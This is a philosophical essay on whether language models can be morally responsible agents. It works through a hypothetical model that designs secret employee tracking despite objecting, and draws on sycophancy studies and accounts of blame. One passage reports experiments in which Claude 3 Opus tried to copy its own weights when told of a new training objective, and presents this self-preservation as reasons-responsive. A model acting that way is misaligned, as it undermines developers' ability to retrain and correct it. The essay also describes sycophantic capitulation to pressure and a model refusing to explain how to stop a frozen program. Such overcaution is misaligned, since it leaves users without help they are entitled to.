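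Vincent has no firm view about how long the span should be, and "sufficiently often" is vague. A more worrying problem is that his account may make a landlord who has cheated every tenant for forty years less blameworthy than one who has cheated once, because the first has responded less often to the reasons against cheating. Vincent could reply that the first landlord responds well to other reasons, but then we need to know which reasons belong together. Fischer's critics raised the same difficulty about his theory.

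The diachronic test is unusually easy to apply to a model, because a popular one may handle more requests in a day than a person faces moral choices in a lifetime. Bugaud's experiment provides a small record of models' responses. Mistral Nemo, which never withheld guidance on surveillance, looks like Fred. Llama 3.3 withheld it about half the time, which is a better record if reasons rather than sampling made the difference. But if we count only the virtual instance in case 1, which had one conversation with the manager, the record is a few messages long. The test is informative only if we pool conversations in which the same kind of process was running.

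### Answering to other people

Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit begin *The Hard Problem of Responsibility* (2015) with a puzzle about why someone we blame failed to respond to a reason. Blaming her implies that she could have responded to it. But if something blocked her capacity to respond, she has an excuse, and if the capacity failed with nothing blocking it, her failure looks like bad luck.

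They answer that our capacity to respond to reasons depends partly on other people. We respond both to the reasons themselves and to people who hold us to account or might do so later. The prospect of having to explain yourself makes you notice reasons you would otherwise overlook, and makes you more likely to act on them. Telling someone "You could have done better" is therefore partly a way of urging them to do better, and it helps sustain the capacity it attributes to them. On this view, a responsible agent must be sensitive to being held responsible.

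This sensitivity to an audience has to be more than a fear of disapproval. The man who keeps his sexist joke to himself is very sensitive to his audience, but only because he wants the women to keep talking to him. For McGeer and Pettit, the women's reaction should help him see what is wrong with the joke.

Suppose that in case 1 the manager shows the finished tracking system to a colleague, who types, "You said this would violate their rights, and then you designed it anyway." The model apologises, withdraws the design and suggests an anonymous staff survey. McGeer and Pettit's account requires this sort of response, but the model might merely be complying with whoever wrote last. To test this, the manager could tell the model to ignore the colleague. If it promptly restores the design, it probably treated her criticism as an instruction. If it still declines, and can explain which part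 of her objection changed its answer, it seems to have accepted her criticism.

We could also test whether the prospect of criticism affects what the model does by telling it, before it starts, that the employees will read the conversation. A refusal would be encouraging, but we should then tell the model that they won't read it. If it then designs the system, it refused only because it expected them to read the conversation.

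### Good objections and bad ones

The colleague's success would show little if the model would also have withdrawn a good answer because someone objected to it. Researchers call this kind of excessive deference to users sycophancy. A system that gives way to any objection isn't responding to reasons, since the quality of the objection doesn't affect what it does.

The obvious test is to vary the objection. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between bare pressure ("Are you sure?"), a note containing evidence, and the same evidence presented as the user's own opinion. A moral version would need facts that bear on the judgment. *BASIL* (2025), a test of sycophancy based on the mathematics of updating beliefs, gives the example of Anna, who skips a friend's wedding because it is too far away. Learning that she supports three children and can't take more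 days off should make us judge her less harshly, whoever tells us.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models can tell helpful pressure from misleading pressure. They gave nine models two-choice questions about facts and morality, then added a message saying that experts, or most people, favoured one of the answers. The message contained no argument. They collected 972,000 responses across all conditions. The table shows results for the most strongly worded messages.

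| Model | Facts: right answers abandoned (%) | Facts: wrong answers corrected (%) | Morality: right answers abandoned (%) | Morality: wrong answers corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.4 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.4 | 48.3 | 68.2 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.3 | 20.8 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| Average of all nine | 31.8 | 40.2 | 37.1 | 36.8 |

Kim and Flanigan summarise each model's results as a ratio:

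A = (share of wrong answers corrected) ÷ (share of right answers abandoned).

If A is 1, pressure is as likely to make a right answer wrong as to make a wrong answer right. The average A was 1.58 for facts and 1.04 for morality, so on moral questions the models seemed unable to distinguish pressure toward a right answer from pressure toward a wrong one. Asking them to reason first made them follow both kinds more often. Telling them to judge independently of other people's opinions made them follow both less often, by nearly the same amount.

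These figures are less damning than they look, because the models' answers to the moral questions matched the benchmark's only 50.3 per cent of the time before any pressure, which is what guessing would achieve. Even GPT-4o managed just 48.6 per cent. A model whose answers bear no relation to the benchmark's cannot recognise which pressure is helpful, so we would expect an A of about 1. The model in case 1 differs because it had already recognised the employees' rights. The study is better evidence of how easily models change their answers. GPT-4o-mini gave up about two-thirds of its moral answers in response to a message that contained no argument, while GPT-4o kept most of its answers.

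Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested newer models on factual questions. They measured how often a model adopted an answer because the user asserted it, and how often it did so because the answer came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. In half of the questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the assertion was correct. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21 per cent of the time and the source 27 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78 per cent of the time and the source 98 per cent.

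Opus looks much less sycophantic mainly because it was harder to persuade. It was not much better at distinguishing a bare opinion from a well-supported one, since each model followed the source only about 1.3 times as often as it followed the user. However, half of the source's assertions were false, and a model that is confident of the right answer has some reason to ignore a textbook that contradicts it.

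An experiment on two small open models suggests that openness to correction and weakness under pressure are hard to separate. Shapira and colleagues used examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 weights out of billions and set them to zero. Both models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Training a model to resist pressure from the manager may therefore make it less likely to accept correction from his colleague.

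Another result from the same study bears on McGeer and Pettit's idea of an audience. The researchers told the frontier models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief influenced the answers about equally in both conditions. This suggests that the models were treating an opinion as stronger evidence than it was, rather than simply seeking the user's approval. But nobody in this experiment criticised a model for anything it had done, so we can't infer that models are indifferent to being held to account.

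Some evidence from moral questions is more favourable. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to give their views on 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, then gave them an argument for a different position. The models closed 30 to 50 per cent of the gap when that position was one or two steps away, but only 7 to 24 per cent when it was at least four steps away, so they didn't give way to just any argument.

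The difference persisted after Wang and Koch allowed for how persuasive another model rated the arguments, so distance itself seems to matter. A good argument might then fail because its conclusion is too far from the model's existing position, as often happens with people. This shouldn't be a problem for the colleague in case 1, since she is only asking the model to act on a judgment it has already made.

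### What happens to the lesson

Suppose the colleague's objection leads the model to withdraw the design because of the employees' rights. She has changed the model's input but not its weights. People also need new input before they can be persuaded, so we need another way to tell whether she persuaded the model or merely altered it.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, borrows a standard from Michael Levin, who arranges systems by the most efficient way to influence them. To change what a mechanical clock does, you have to alter its parts. You can train a pigeon with rewards, without altering its neurons. With a person, you can often just give a reason, and the person works out the rest. The colleague wrote one sentence, and the model worked out from it what to withdraw and what to offer instead, so by this standard it responded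 to her criticism.

An apology alone wouldn't be enough. Fleig-Goldstein describes image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised when the user pointed this out, and drew another elephant. Newer models handle this example better, but a model in case 1 could similarly apologise and then return the tracking system under the name "engagement dashboard".

When the conversation ends, the model normally keeps nothing from it, so the next morning a manager at another chain can make the same request and get the same design. The model may still have been responding to reasons the day before, because it's possible to respond to criticism without being able to learn from it. A man with severe amnesia, for example, might be ashamed when his wife tells him he has been rude, apologise sincerely to their guest, and then be rude again the next day.

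Some chat services save notes that the model can read in later conversations, much as the man might keep a diary. If a note contains only "colleague objected to secret tracking", the model still has to recognise why the objection matters. The notes are also usually tied to one user's account, so they wouldn't help the employees at the other chain.

This forgetting matters more on Vincent's account than on McGeer and Pettit's. If no lesson carries over from one conversation to the next, the model's record won't improve, however well it responds within each one. But the model can anticipate blame without remembering any. It has learned from a vast amount of text in which people complain about unfair treatment, so it could in principle foresee the colleague's objection without having met her.

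Now suppose that the colleague reports the conversation to the developer, who retrains the model to refuse such requests. Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of the Meta and Ai2 models suggests that post-training can make this sort of difference. The retrained model may never design such a system again, which is the best outcome for the employees. But the developer, not the model, considered the complaint and decided that it was fair. If he had decided that the model should be more obliging to employers, the same procedure would have made it so. A model cannot reject bad training examples in the way that a person can reject unfair criticism.

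Retraining changes a model without persuading it of anything, though the changed model may respond to reasons better than the old one did. In the same way, a drug that cured an addict's craving would leave him better able to act on reasons he already recognised.

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and the developer trains it on the revisions. Fleig-Goldstein compares this to giving the model a conscience. The model's own judgment influences what it learns, even though the developer chose the principles.

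### Correcting one's own violations

Fleig-Goldstein thinks an AI system can be accountable if it has strong enough commitments to the relevant norms. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, he takes commitment to include accepting criticism when you fall short and being prepared to do better. You can therefore break a norm and still be committed to it.

To detect commitments without guessing at a machine's beliefs, he looks for what he calls meta-reflection. A system has this capacity if, when its limitations change, it adjusts its strategy as needed to keep doing as well as it can at a goal. A limitation can be anything about the system that impedes its performance, including misleading text in its context. GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 = 7 if a user insisted, while GPT-4 kept to the correct answer, which he counts as a limited commitment to getting arithmetic right. One system is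 more strongly committed than another if it fails under only some of the limitations that make the other fail.

This approach can distinguish weakness from a principled exception. Imagine two vegans who would both eat meat if they were starving on a desert island. One thinks it would be wrong and would hold out if she had more willpower. The other thinks starvation makes it permissible, so more willpower wouldn't stop her. Llama-3.1-8B resembles the vegan who lacks willpower, because in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment it was much less likely to break norms when it reasoned first.

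Fleig-Goldstein then sorts failures by the limitation that caused them. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. If he misses it because he is thinking about work, he is to blame, but we can forgive him and let him keep his licence. If he misses it because he is drunk, and keeps doing it, he isn't competent to drive. The main question is whether the agent could reasonably improve.

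For case 1, this has the odd result that we may blame the model only if it takes criticism well. A model with fixed weights can improve only within a conversation. If one fair objection is enough to make it withdraw the design and not return to it, its failure is like the preoccupied driver's, and it is blameworthy. If it apologises but keeps producing the same system, it is incompetent, and blame is out of place. We also stop blaming people once we conclude that they can't do any better.

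The proposal is much less convincing as a sufficient condition for accountability. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster resourceful enough to order its own bread would be committed to toasting, and that even a stream finding its way downhill might have a very weak commitment. He adds that such weak commitments don't make a system responsible, but a strong commitment wouldn't be enough either. On his account, a system that recycles only to deceive people is still committed to recycling. Similarly, a model could be very persistent and inventive in avoiding surveillance work purely to protect its developer's reputation. It would have a strong commitment without acting for any moral reason, so we would still need something like Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the agent recognise moral reasons.

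The ability to recognise and correct one's own violations is more plausible as a necessary condition. It would be pointless to demand that an agent explain itself if it couldn't see what it had done wrong, however carefully we told it. The proposal also suggests a test in which nobody criticises the model. After the model has designed the tracking system, we could ask it to review its work and see whether it raises the employees' rights and changes the design. We should also ask it to review a harmless shift planner, to check that it doesn't report violations in whatever it reviews.

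### Blame that comes too late

A person who can't learn from blame may still deserve it. Suppose a man confesses on his deathbed that he framed a colleague, who spent ten years in prison. He will be dead by the evening, so blame can't improve his conduct, but the colleague's resentment seems fitting. Philosophers use the term "basic desert" for deserving blame just because one knowingly did wrong, whether or not the blame does any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* associates basic desert with backward-looking blame and notes that sceptics think nobody meets the conditions for it. Their doubts therefore also apply to people who learn well from blame.

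If the dying man deserves blame, the model in case 1 is not excused merely because it will forget the colleague's objection. His case is consistent with McGeer and Pettit's view, though, because when he framed his colleague, he could presumably have been moved by the thought of having to answer for it. A harder case is a torturer who understands every objection to what he does and has spent his life laughing at them. Fleig-Goldstein denies that anyone can be both competent and beyond reform. He would allow us to lock up the torturer as someone incapable of following moral norms, but not as punishment he deserves. Vincent's test may also excuse the torturer if he has ignored such reasons for long enough.

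Most people would find this hard to accept, and Fischer and Ravizza don't have to accept it. They can hold the torturer responsible if he recognises that his victims' pain counts against what he does and would have stopped for some sufficient reason, such as the arrival of the police. So responding to blame seems too much to require of every responsible agent, but it can still be excellent evidence of control. If the model in case 1 withdraws the design after a good objection, and would have kept it after an equally forceful bad one, it has acted on the employees' rights in almost the same situation in which it had just ignored them. This is much closer to what Mele and McKenna wanted to know about Fred than how he would act in a fire.

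## Would a reasons-responsive model be culpable or only an agent-like tool?

A model that passed both halves of Fischer and Ravizza's test might still not be culpable, because it would also have to meet their ownership requirement and the separate epistemic condition. Philosophers who agreed that a model met all these conditions could still disagree about whether it was a culpable agent, an imitation of one, an instrument of human control, or something partway between a tool and a person. On any of these views, the manager in case 1 would be to blame for what he asked for.

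Suppose, then, that the model in case 1 recognises moral reasons in an understandable pattern and sometimes refuses requests because of them.

### Ownership and knowledge

To own its mechanism, the model must believe, based on the evidence, that its choices affect the world and that people could fairly resent it for them. A model can easily write "I am responsible for this design", but Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that machines can "stand behind their words". They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something commits you to defending it and acting accordingly. In his example, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run, so the child can't really mean it. Sparrow and Flenady infer that machines can't make assertions from the premise that machines aren't morally responsible, so it would be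 circular to use their conclusion to show that a model can't take responsibility. But Brandom's example suggests testing whether the model, after calling itself responsible, checks its design for harm to the employees and corrects it before anyone complains.

It is hard to tell whether a trained belief rests on evidence. timfduffy would like models' training data to include arguments that models are moral agents, while Sekatskaya says that developers currently instruct models to see themselves as passive tools. If a developer can produce either self-description, neither is good evidence of what the model has worked out about itself. Children also come to see themselves as responsible partly because adults treat them that way, but a child has evidence of her own, such as seeing her brother cry after she hits him. We could test whether a model also relies on evidence by changing the evidence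 it has. If it learns that the manager has deleted the design unread, it should stop saying that the design could harm the employees. If it accepts responsibility in the same words whatever we tell it, it has probably just learned a phrase.

The origin of a model's values is a further difficulty for calling it culpable. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes "bypassing" views, on which manipulation matters because it changes people's attitudes without going through their capacities for controlling their own minds. Post-training seems to do this. Sekatskaya argues that if artificial agents are possible, imposing values on them in this way combines coercion with manipulation. But a base model, like a newborn, may have no capacity for self-control to bypass. In reply to Pereboom's manipulation argument, Fischer says he thinks people can be responsible even if someone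 deliberately designed them at the beginning of their lives, but not if someone manipulates them directly when they act. By this standard, a model might own the dispositions it had when its developer released it, but not a decision that an engineer produced by secretly altering its internal state during the conversation.

The epistemic condition looks easier to meet, because the model in case 1 said that secret tracking would violate the employees' rights. But it also has to know what it is doing, and it might have taken the request for a test or a piece of fiction. If it had good reason to think that no employees existed, it would have an excuse like John's when he mistook the treadmill button for a light switch. Uncertainty alone would not excuse it, just as it would not excuse a hunter who fires at a shape that might be a person. A model that has opened real staff messages to install the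 system would have even less of an excuse.

### If a person would be to blame

The argument for culpability compares the model with a human consultant. Suppose a consultant tells the manager that secret tracking would violate the employees' rights, then designs the system anyway. We would blame him if he could have acted on the reason he recognised, knew what he was doing, and acted from a mechanism of his own. If the model meets the same conditions, anyone who wants to exempt it must find some other morally relevant difference, and being made of silicon isn't obviously one.

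timfduffy argues in roughly this way, but partly on the ground that treating models as responsible would lead them to act better. This supports holding them responsible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from their being responsible. You might scold a puppy because scolding works without thinking that it deserves blame. timfduffy also accepts that on views based on desert, responsibility depends on the kind of consciousness humans have, and admits to having no idea whether models have it. His case for culpability is therefore weakest for the kind of blame at issue here, which a wrongdoer deserves whether or not it does any good.

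A reader's comment on his post suggests a deeper problem. The reader says that we blame people partly out of convention, and that many of our theories began as attempts to explain that convention. If so, the theories may omit conditions that every normal adult meets, such as being capable of suffering, because nobody needed to ask about them. Blomberg's *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* does include a similar condition. It lists five conditions that are together sufficient for responsibility, one of which is an ability to feel and understand moral sentiments such as guilt and indignation. A model without feelings would not meet all five, but it might still be responsible, because Blomberg allows that some of them may not be necessary.

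Sparrow and Flenady hold that we can make sense of blaming something only if we can imagine it feeling remorse, and imagine ourselves feeling remorse for blaming it unjustly. Suppose the employees spend a week resenting the consultant, then discover that the manager forged the messages in which the consultant agreed to help. They would owe the consultant an apology. If the manager had forged the model's answers instead, it is much less clear that they would owe the model anything.

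Their explanation is that machines lack the expressive faces and bodies we need to tell remorse from, say, irritation at being caught. This is less persuasive, because we can recognise remorse in a letter from someone we have never met, although Sparrow and Flenady could reply that we learned what remorse was from people's faces. They acknowledge that the details of their view are controversial. But the example of the forged messages has some force even without the explanation. If nothing we did to a model could wrong it, blaming it unfairly would do it no injustice, and it is hard to see what we would mean by saying it deserved the blame.

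A weaker argument for culpability is that the employees have suffered a wrong, so somebody must be to blame, and if no human is, it must be the model. The philosopher David Copp argued this way about organisations whose members all have excuses. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) reply in *Artificial agents* that something bad can happen without anyone being to blame, as in a pure accident. They add that people who seem innocent may be indirectly to blame, like a drunk driver who could no longer control the car but could have decided earlier not to drive.

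### Imitating moral control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish two kinds of agent. A minimal agent has states such as beliefs and desires, and can reason and act on its own. A moral agent can also recognise moral reasons and act on them, which gives it what they call moral control. They mostly assume that organisations are moral agents and that autonomous machines are only minimal ones. But they think people should build machines that "emulate" moral control, meaning that the machines act as if they responded to moral reasons.

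An agent has a control gap if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use risk to explain how much control that is. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes others to unacceptable risk. A careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes doesn't have one, however terrible the crash. The acceptable level of risk can differ between kinds of agent, and we may reasonably demand more of machines than of people.

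If the model in case 1 only imitates moral control, it has a control gap, because it designs systems that violate people's rights. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would blame the gap on its "enablers", the people who designed it, built it or set the rules for its use, because they have a duty to prevent such gaps. They are to blame for the gap even if no manager ever exploits it. If a manager does, they are also indirectly to blame for the result, unless they have an excuse of their own.

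This account avoids what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the "anthropomorphic mistake", which is to ask how much blame a human would deserve for the same act and then insist that someone must bear that much. They say a young child is a better comparison for a minimal agent. When a toddler breaks a vase even though the parents were being careful, we don't conclude that there is blame left to assign.

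They also give a more formal argument that there can't be a "responsibility gap", which they define as a case where blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did but no human being can be blamed. The argument is as follows.

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it to someone.

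It follows that blame can't be both fitting and impossible to attribute. The argument is valid, but the employees could accept that no blame is missing and still object to a system that can seriously harm them without anyone being at fault. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can agree, since they want enablers to close control gaps regardless of who is to blame.

But they define moral control by Fischer and Ravizza's two abilities, receptivity and reactivity, so a machine that really had both would be a moral agent rather than an imitation of one, and we could blame it. The model we are supposing passes that test, so by their definitions it belongs with the consultant. The imitation answer fits a model that has learned to refuse whatever resembles familiar wrongdoing and would make mistakes when the facts were new. If a model's refusals followed the moral reasons however we changed the case, anyone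 who still called it an imitation would need to say what it lacked, such as ownership or feeling.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close a control gap, and only one of them creates a moral agent. In case 1, the developer could try to give the model genuine moral control. It could also have a trained person review any staff-monitoring design, add a filter that blocks such designs, or bar employers from using the model for this purpose. The last two reduce the risk, so the model needs less moral control. A developer who is unsure whether a culpable machine is possible, or desirable, can therefore meet its obligations to the employees without building one.

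### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use Fischer and Ravizza's theory to ask when human beings remain in control of, and responsible for, what an autonomous weapon does. They treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and adapt the theory's two conditions to that larger process, replacing reasons-responsiveness with tracking and ownership with tracing.

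The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which says that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. One example is a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but researchers found that it was relying on the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking snow. We could test in steps whether a language model tracks moral reasons.

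1. Decide whose reasons the system should track. They may be those of the user, the designers, or the people who make the law.
2. Decide which of those reasons are relevant. A self-driving car has to respond to traffic rules but not to the laws of war.
3. Change the facts, for example by having the employees agree to the tracking, and check that the system responds.
4. Change the relevant people's reasons and check that the system responds to that too.
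5. Decide how reliable it has to be. A robot in a hospital should respond better to signs of distress than one in a shop.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Something similar could happen in case 1 if the developer's staff knew the model would design illegal systems but left the matter to customers, while the manager assumed the model would refuse anything illegal.

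On this view, the model doesn't have to take responsibility for its own mechanism, because a human does. Like a car's responsive steering, the model's sensitivity to reasons is valuable because it lets people do what they have reason to do.

But people can also use a responsive instrument to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it in an unlawful attack. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it tracks the commander's bad reasons and the attack traces back to the commander. If the manager's reasons are the relevant ones in case 1, the model is likewise under control when it designs the tracking system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of result because they think control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good.

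Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that systems should track normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of an act, rather than motivating reasons, the considerations that move someone. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain. If it isn't going to rain, her motivating reason doesn't correspond to any normative one. Similarly, the manager wants the tracking system, but the employees' rights give him a sufficient reason not to have it. A model that designs it is therefore following what he wants rather than tracking his normative reasons.

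This seems a better account of case 1, but it makes "human control" a rather strange name for the result. Suppose the manager wants the system, the developer approves, and the law allows it. If the employees' rights still outweigh all this, a model that tracks normative reasons will refuse, against the wishes of everyone with any say over it. We would hope for this from a conscientious employee, but it is odd to expect it of an instrument.

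The reasons in a case, once weighed, also may not favour a single option, as Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. The employees' rights settle case 1. But suppose a shop wants to record the location of staff who work alone at night so it can send help if someone attacks them. Privacy and safety might both matter so much that neither choice is clearly better. A system then can't find the right answer by tracking reasons, so someone or something has to choose.

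Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions specify when human beings are in control. Even if a model met them perfectly, that would not show that it was only an instrument. A nurse may respond to a hospital's reasons, and her supervisor may understand her work and accept responsibility for it, but she is still responsible for what she does. To conclude that the model is a mere tool, we would need a further reason, such as its failure to meet the ownership condition.

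### Can engineers leave the agent out?

An architecture called GRACE helps test whether a system could respond to reasons without being something we can blame. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object that most AI systems mix moral considerations with the pursuit of goals in a single process that nobody can inspect. GRACE separates these tasks into three parts. A Moral Module uses explicit logical rules to work out which kinds of action are permissible. A Decision-Making Module, which can contain almost any AI system, chooses the most effective action of those kinds. A Guard then blocks the action if it isn't permissible. A Moral Advisor, who may be a person or a committee, corrects the rules by saying what the system should have done and why.

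Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant. Its rules require it to protect private information, including a patient's location. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. Because of the privacy rule, the assistant does nothing useful. The Moral Advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable harm, so the Moral Module adds a rule requiring such reports and ranks it above privacy. Next time, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The rules don't rank reporting the harm against respecting this wish, so the Decision-Making Module has to choose. If it decides to report, the Guard checks that the assistant is calling an emergency number.

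With suitable rules, GRACE could handle case 1 well. It could forbid a secret system that scores each employee, permit an anonymous survey, and change its answer if the employees agreed to the tracking. Its decisions might look like those of a reasons-responsive model. But few people would resent a set of logical rules for a bad decision, and if a rule were missing, we would look for whoever should have supplied it.

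A possible lack of ownership explains this reaction better than the division into parts does. Fischer and Ravizza's mechanism could include all three modules. Organisations also divide up their work, with lawyers raising objections and managers pursuing profits, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that organisations can be moral agents. But nothing in GRACE requires the system to see itself as a fair target of resentment, and the Moral Advisor has the final say over its standards. GRACE could therefore respond to reasons in a regular way and still lack ownership, so on Fischer and Ravizza's theory it would be an agent-like tool. One could object that the Moral Module only detects features that someone has listed, in which case the system might fail the receptivity condition too. Jahn and colleagues avoid the issue by taking an "as-if" approach, without claiming that such systems are moral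 agents.

But a model that is already an agent wouldn't stop being one inside GRACE. Suppose the Decision-Making Module contains a model that meets every condition for responsibility. If it proposes the tracking system and the Guard blocks it, the model may still be to blame, just as it may be when a filter replaces its design. The model would also still make some decisions itself, such as whether to report the patient when the rules permit either choice. So engineers can probably build a reasons-responsive system that isn't culpable, but putting a culpable model in a safer system wouldn't remove its culpability.

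### Degrees of agency

Sekatskaya rejects the assumption that something must be either a mindless tool or a full agent. She lists five capacities that an artificial agent would need:

- keeping itself in operation
- starting actions without a prompt
- carrying beliefs and intentions forward over time
- responding to reasons
- keeping a stable personality

She places current language models somewhere in the middle of a spectrum. They reason well within a conversation, she says, but most publicly available ones act only when someone sends them a request, and they lack the lasting memory and identity of a full agent.

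As evidence of self-preservation, Sekatskaya cites experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) on Claude 3 Opus, an early Anthropic model. In one setting, the model tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of runs, compared with 0.5 per cent when it had no information about a new training objective. Sekatskaya considers this behaviour responsive to reasons from the model's own point of view, although its developer did not want it.

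The idea that responsibility comes in degrees fits how we treat children. We blame a twelve-year-old for stealing, but less than we would blame an adult, and we think children become responsible gradually. The idea also lets us say that a model with an adult's grasp of moral arguments is more of an agent than a thermostat.

But Sekatskaya requires only weak reasons-responsiveness, which Fischer and Ravizza found insufficient and which even the *Ham on Rye* shoplifter has. Her theory could require moderate responsiveness instead without much change. Some of the small models that changed their judgments after an irrelevant passage might then rank much lower on the scale.

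A more serious problem is that a model's position on this scale may not correspond to how much blame it deserves. Someone who doesn't care whether she lives or dies is no less to blame for a cruel act. If a model became better at avoiding deletion, it would be more of an agent by Sekatskaya's criteria, but no more culpable for designing the tracking system. A system can also meet some of her criteria without meeting others. She points out that animals could start actions long before any of them could reason about what to do, while language models can reason in detail but may do nothing until prompted. A twelve-year-old has most of an adult's capacities to a lesser degree, but a model may have some of them to a greater degree and lack others altogether, so it isn't halfway to adulthood in any ordinary sense.

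Her view of training complicates matters further. If training an agent by force is coercive or manipulative, a model high on the scale may have an excuse that a simpler one doesn't need. A model that designs the tracking system because it expects its developer to retrain it for refusing resembles someone acting under a threat. But nothing in case 1 suggests that the model was afraid of anything.

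### The three cases

The table compares what the four answers imply, assuming in case 2 that the model refused because of the employees' rights.

| Answer | Case 1: the model objects, then designs the tracking system | Case 2: the model refuses to design it | Case 3: the model won't explain how to stop a frozen program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpable agent | The model deserves blame, and so does the manager | The model deserves credit | The model made a mistake, with little to blame it for |
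| Imitation of moral control | The developer is to blame for a control gap, unless it has an excuse | Any credit belongs to the people who built the model | This is a defect, and a control gap only if such refusals create unacceptable risks |
| Instrument of human control | The model followed the manager's wishes but not the reasons he had, and people are to blame | The model tracked the relevant human reasons | The model tracked a word, as the wolf program tracked snow |
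| Agency in degrees | The model deserves some blame, probably less than a consultant would | The model deserves some credit | The model deserves hardly any blame |

### Accomplices

Even if the model in case 1 is culpable, the manager cannot lessen his own blame by saying that it should have refused, because blame is not a fixed amount that wrongdoers divide between them. If he had asked the human consultant to design the system, the consultant's guilt would not have reduced his own.

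Blomberg defends a stronger claim, that one person can be fully to blame for something another person freely does. In his main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. He tells Omar the truth, 80 per cent confident that Mouzone will die as a result. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so. Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, with the same 80 per cent chance of success. In both cases, Stringer does something under his direct control, intending it to lead to Mouzone's death, and it does so as he planned. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is just as much to blame for the killing when he acts through Omar as when he uses a gun, though Omar, unlike the gun, is also to blame.

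So the manager can know that he is to blame without knowing whether the model is more like Omar or the gun. Many philosophers would deny that Stringer is responsible for Omar's act, although some of them would hold him responsible for Mouzone's death. Blomberg thinks the distinction between responsibility for the act and responsibility for the death has no moral importance. Even those who disagree with Blomberg can blame the manager, because he did more than supply information. He asked for the system and would use it on his employees himself.

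If anything, the model's culpability might count against the manager. Blomberg suggests that Stringer may have committed an additional wrong by corrupting Omar, because he made Omar a wrongdoer too. A manager who persuades a culpable model to act against its own judgment might likewise have wronged the model, which he couldn't do if it were only a tool.

The manager would have a better excuse if the model had falsely assured him that the tracking was legal and harmless, but in case 1 it told him the opposite. If he had asked in good faith and received that assurance, he might not have met the epistemic condition, at least if he had no reason to doubt the answer.

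The developer's position is different, because it presumably didn't intend anyone to track union supporters. Blomberg thinks people can also be to blame for someone else's free act if they bring it about recklessly or negligently, though less so than if they had intended it. How much blame the developer deserves therefore depends on what it knew and what it could reasonably have done. If its tests had shown that the model often designed secret surveillance systems, releasing it without further precautions would be reckless. If the model had passed every test a careful developer would run, the developer would be more like the driver with the sun in her eyes.

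A developer might hope to benefit from the idea of a culpable model by training it to accept the blame for whatever the developer's customers do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks address a similar worry about people who use artificial agents to escape blame. They reply that anyone who deliberately arranges for a machine to do wrong in their place is indirectly to blame for what it does, so the plan fails to avoid blame.
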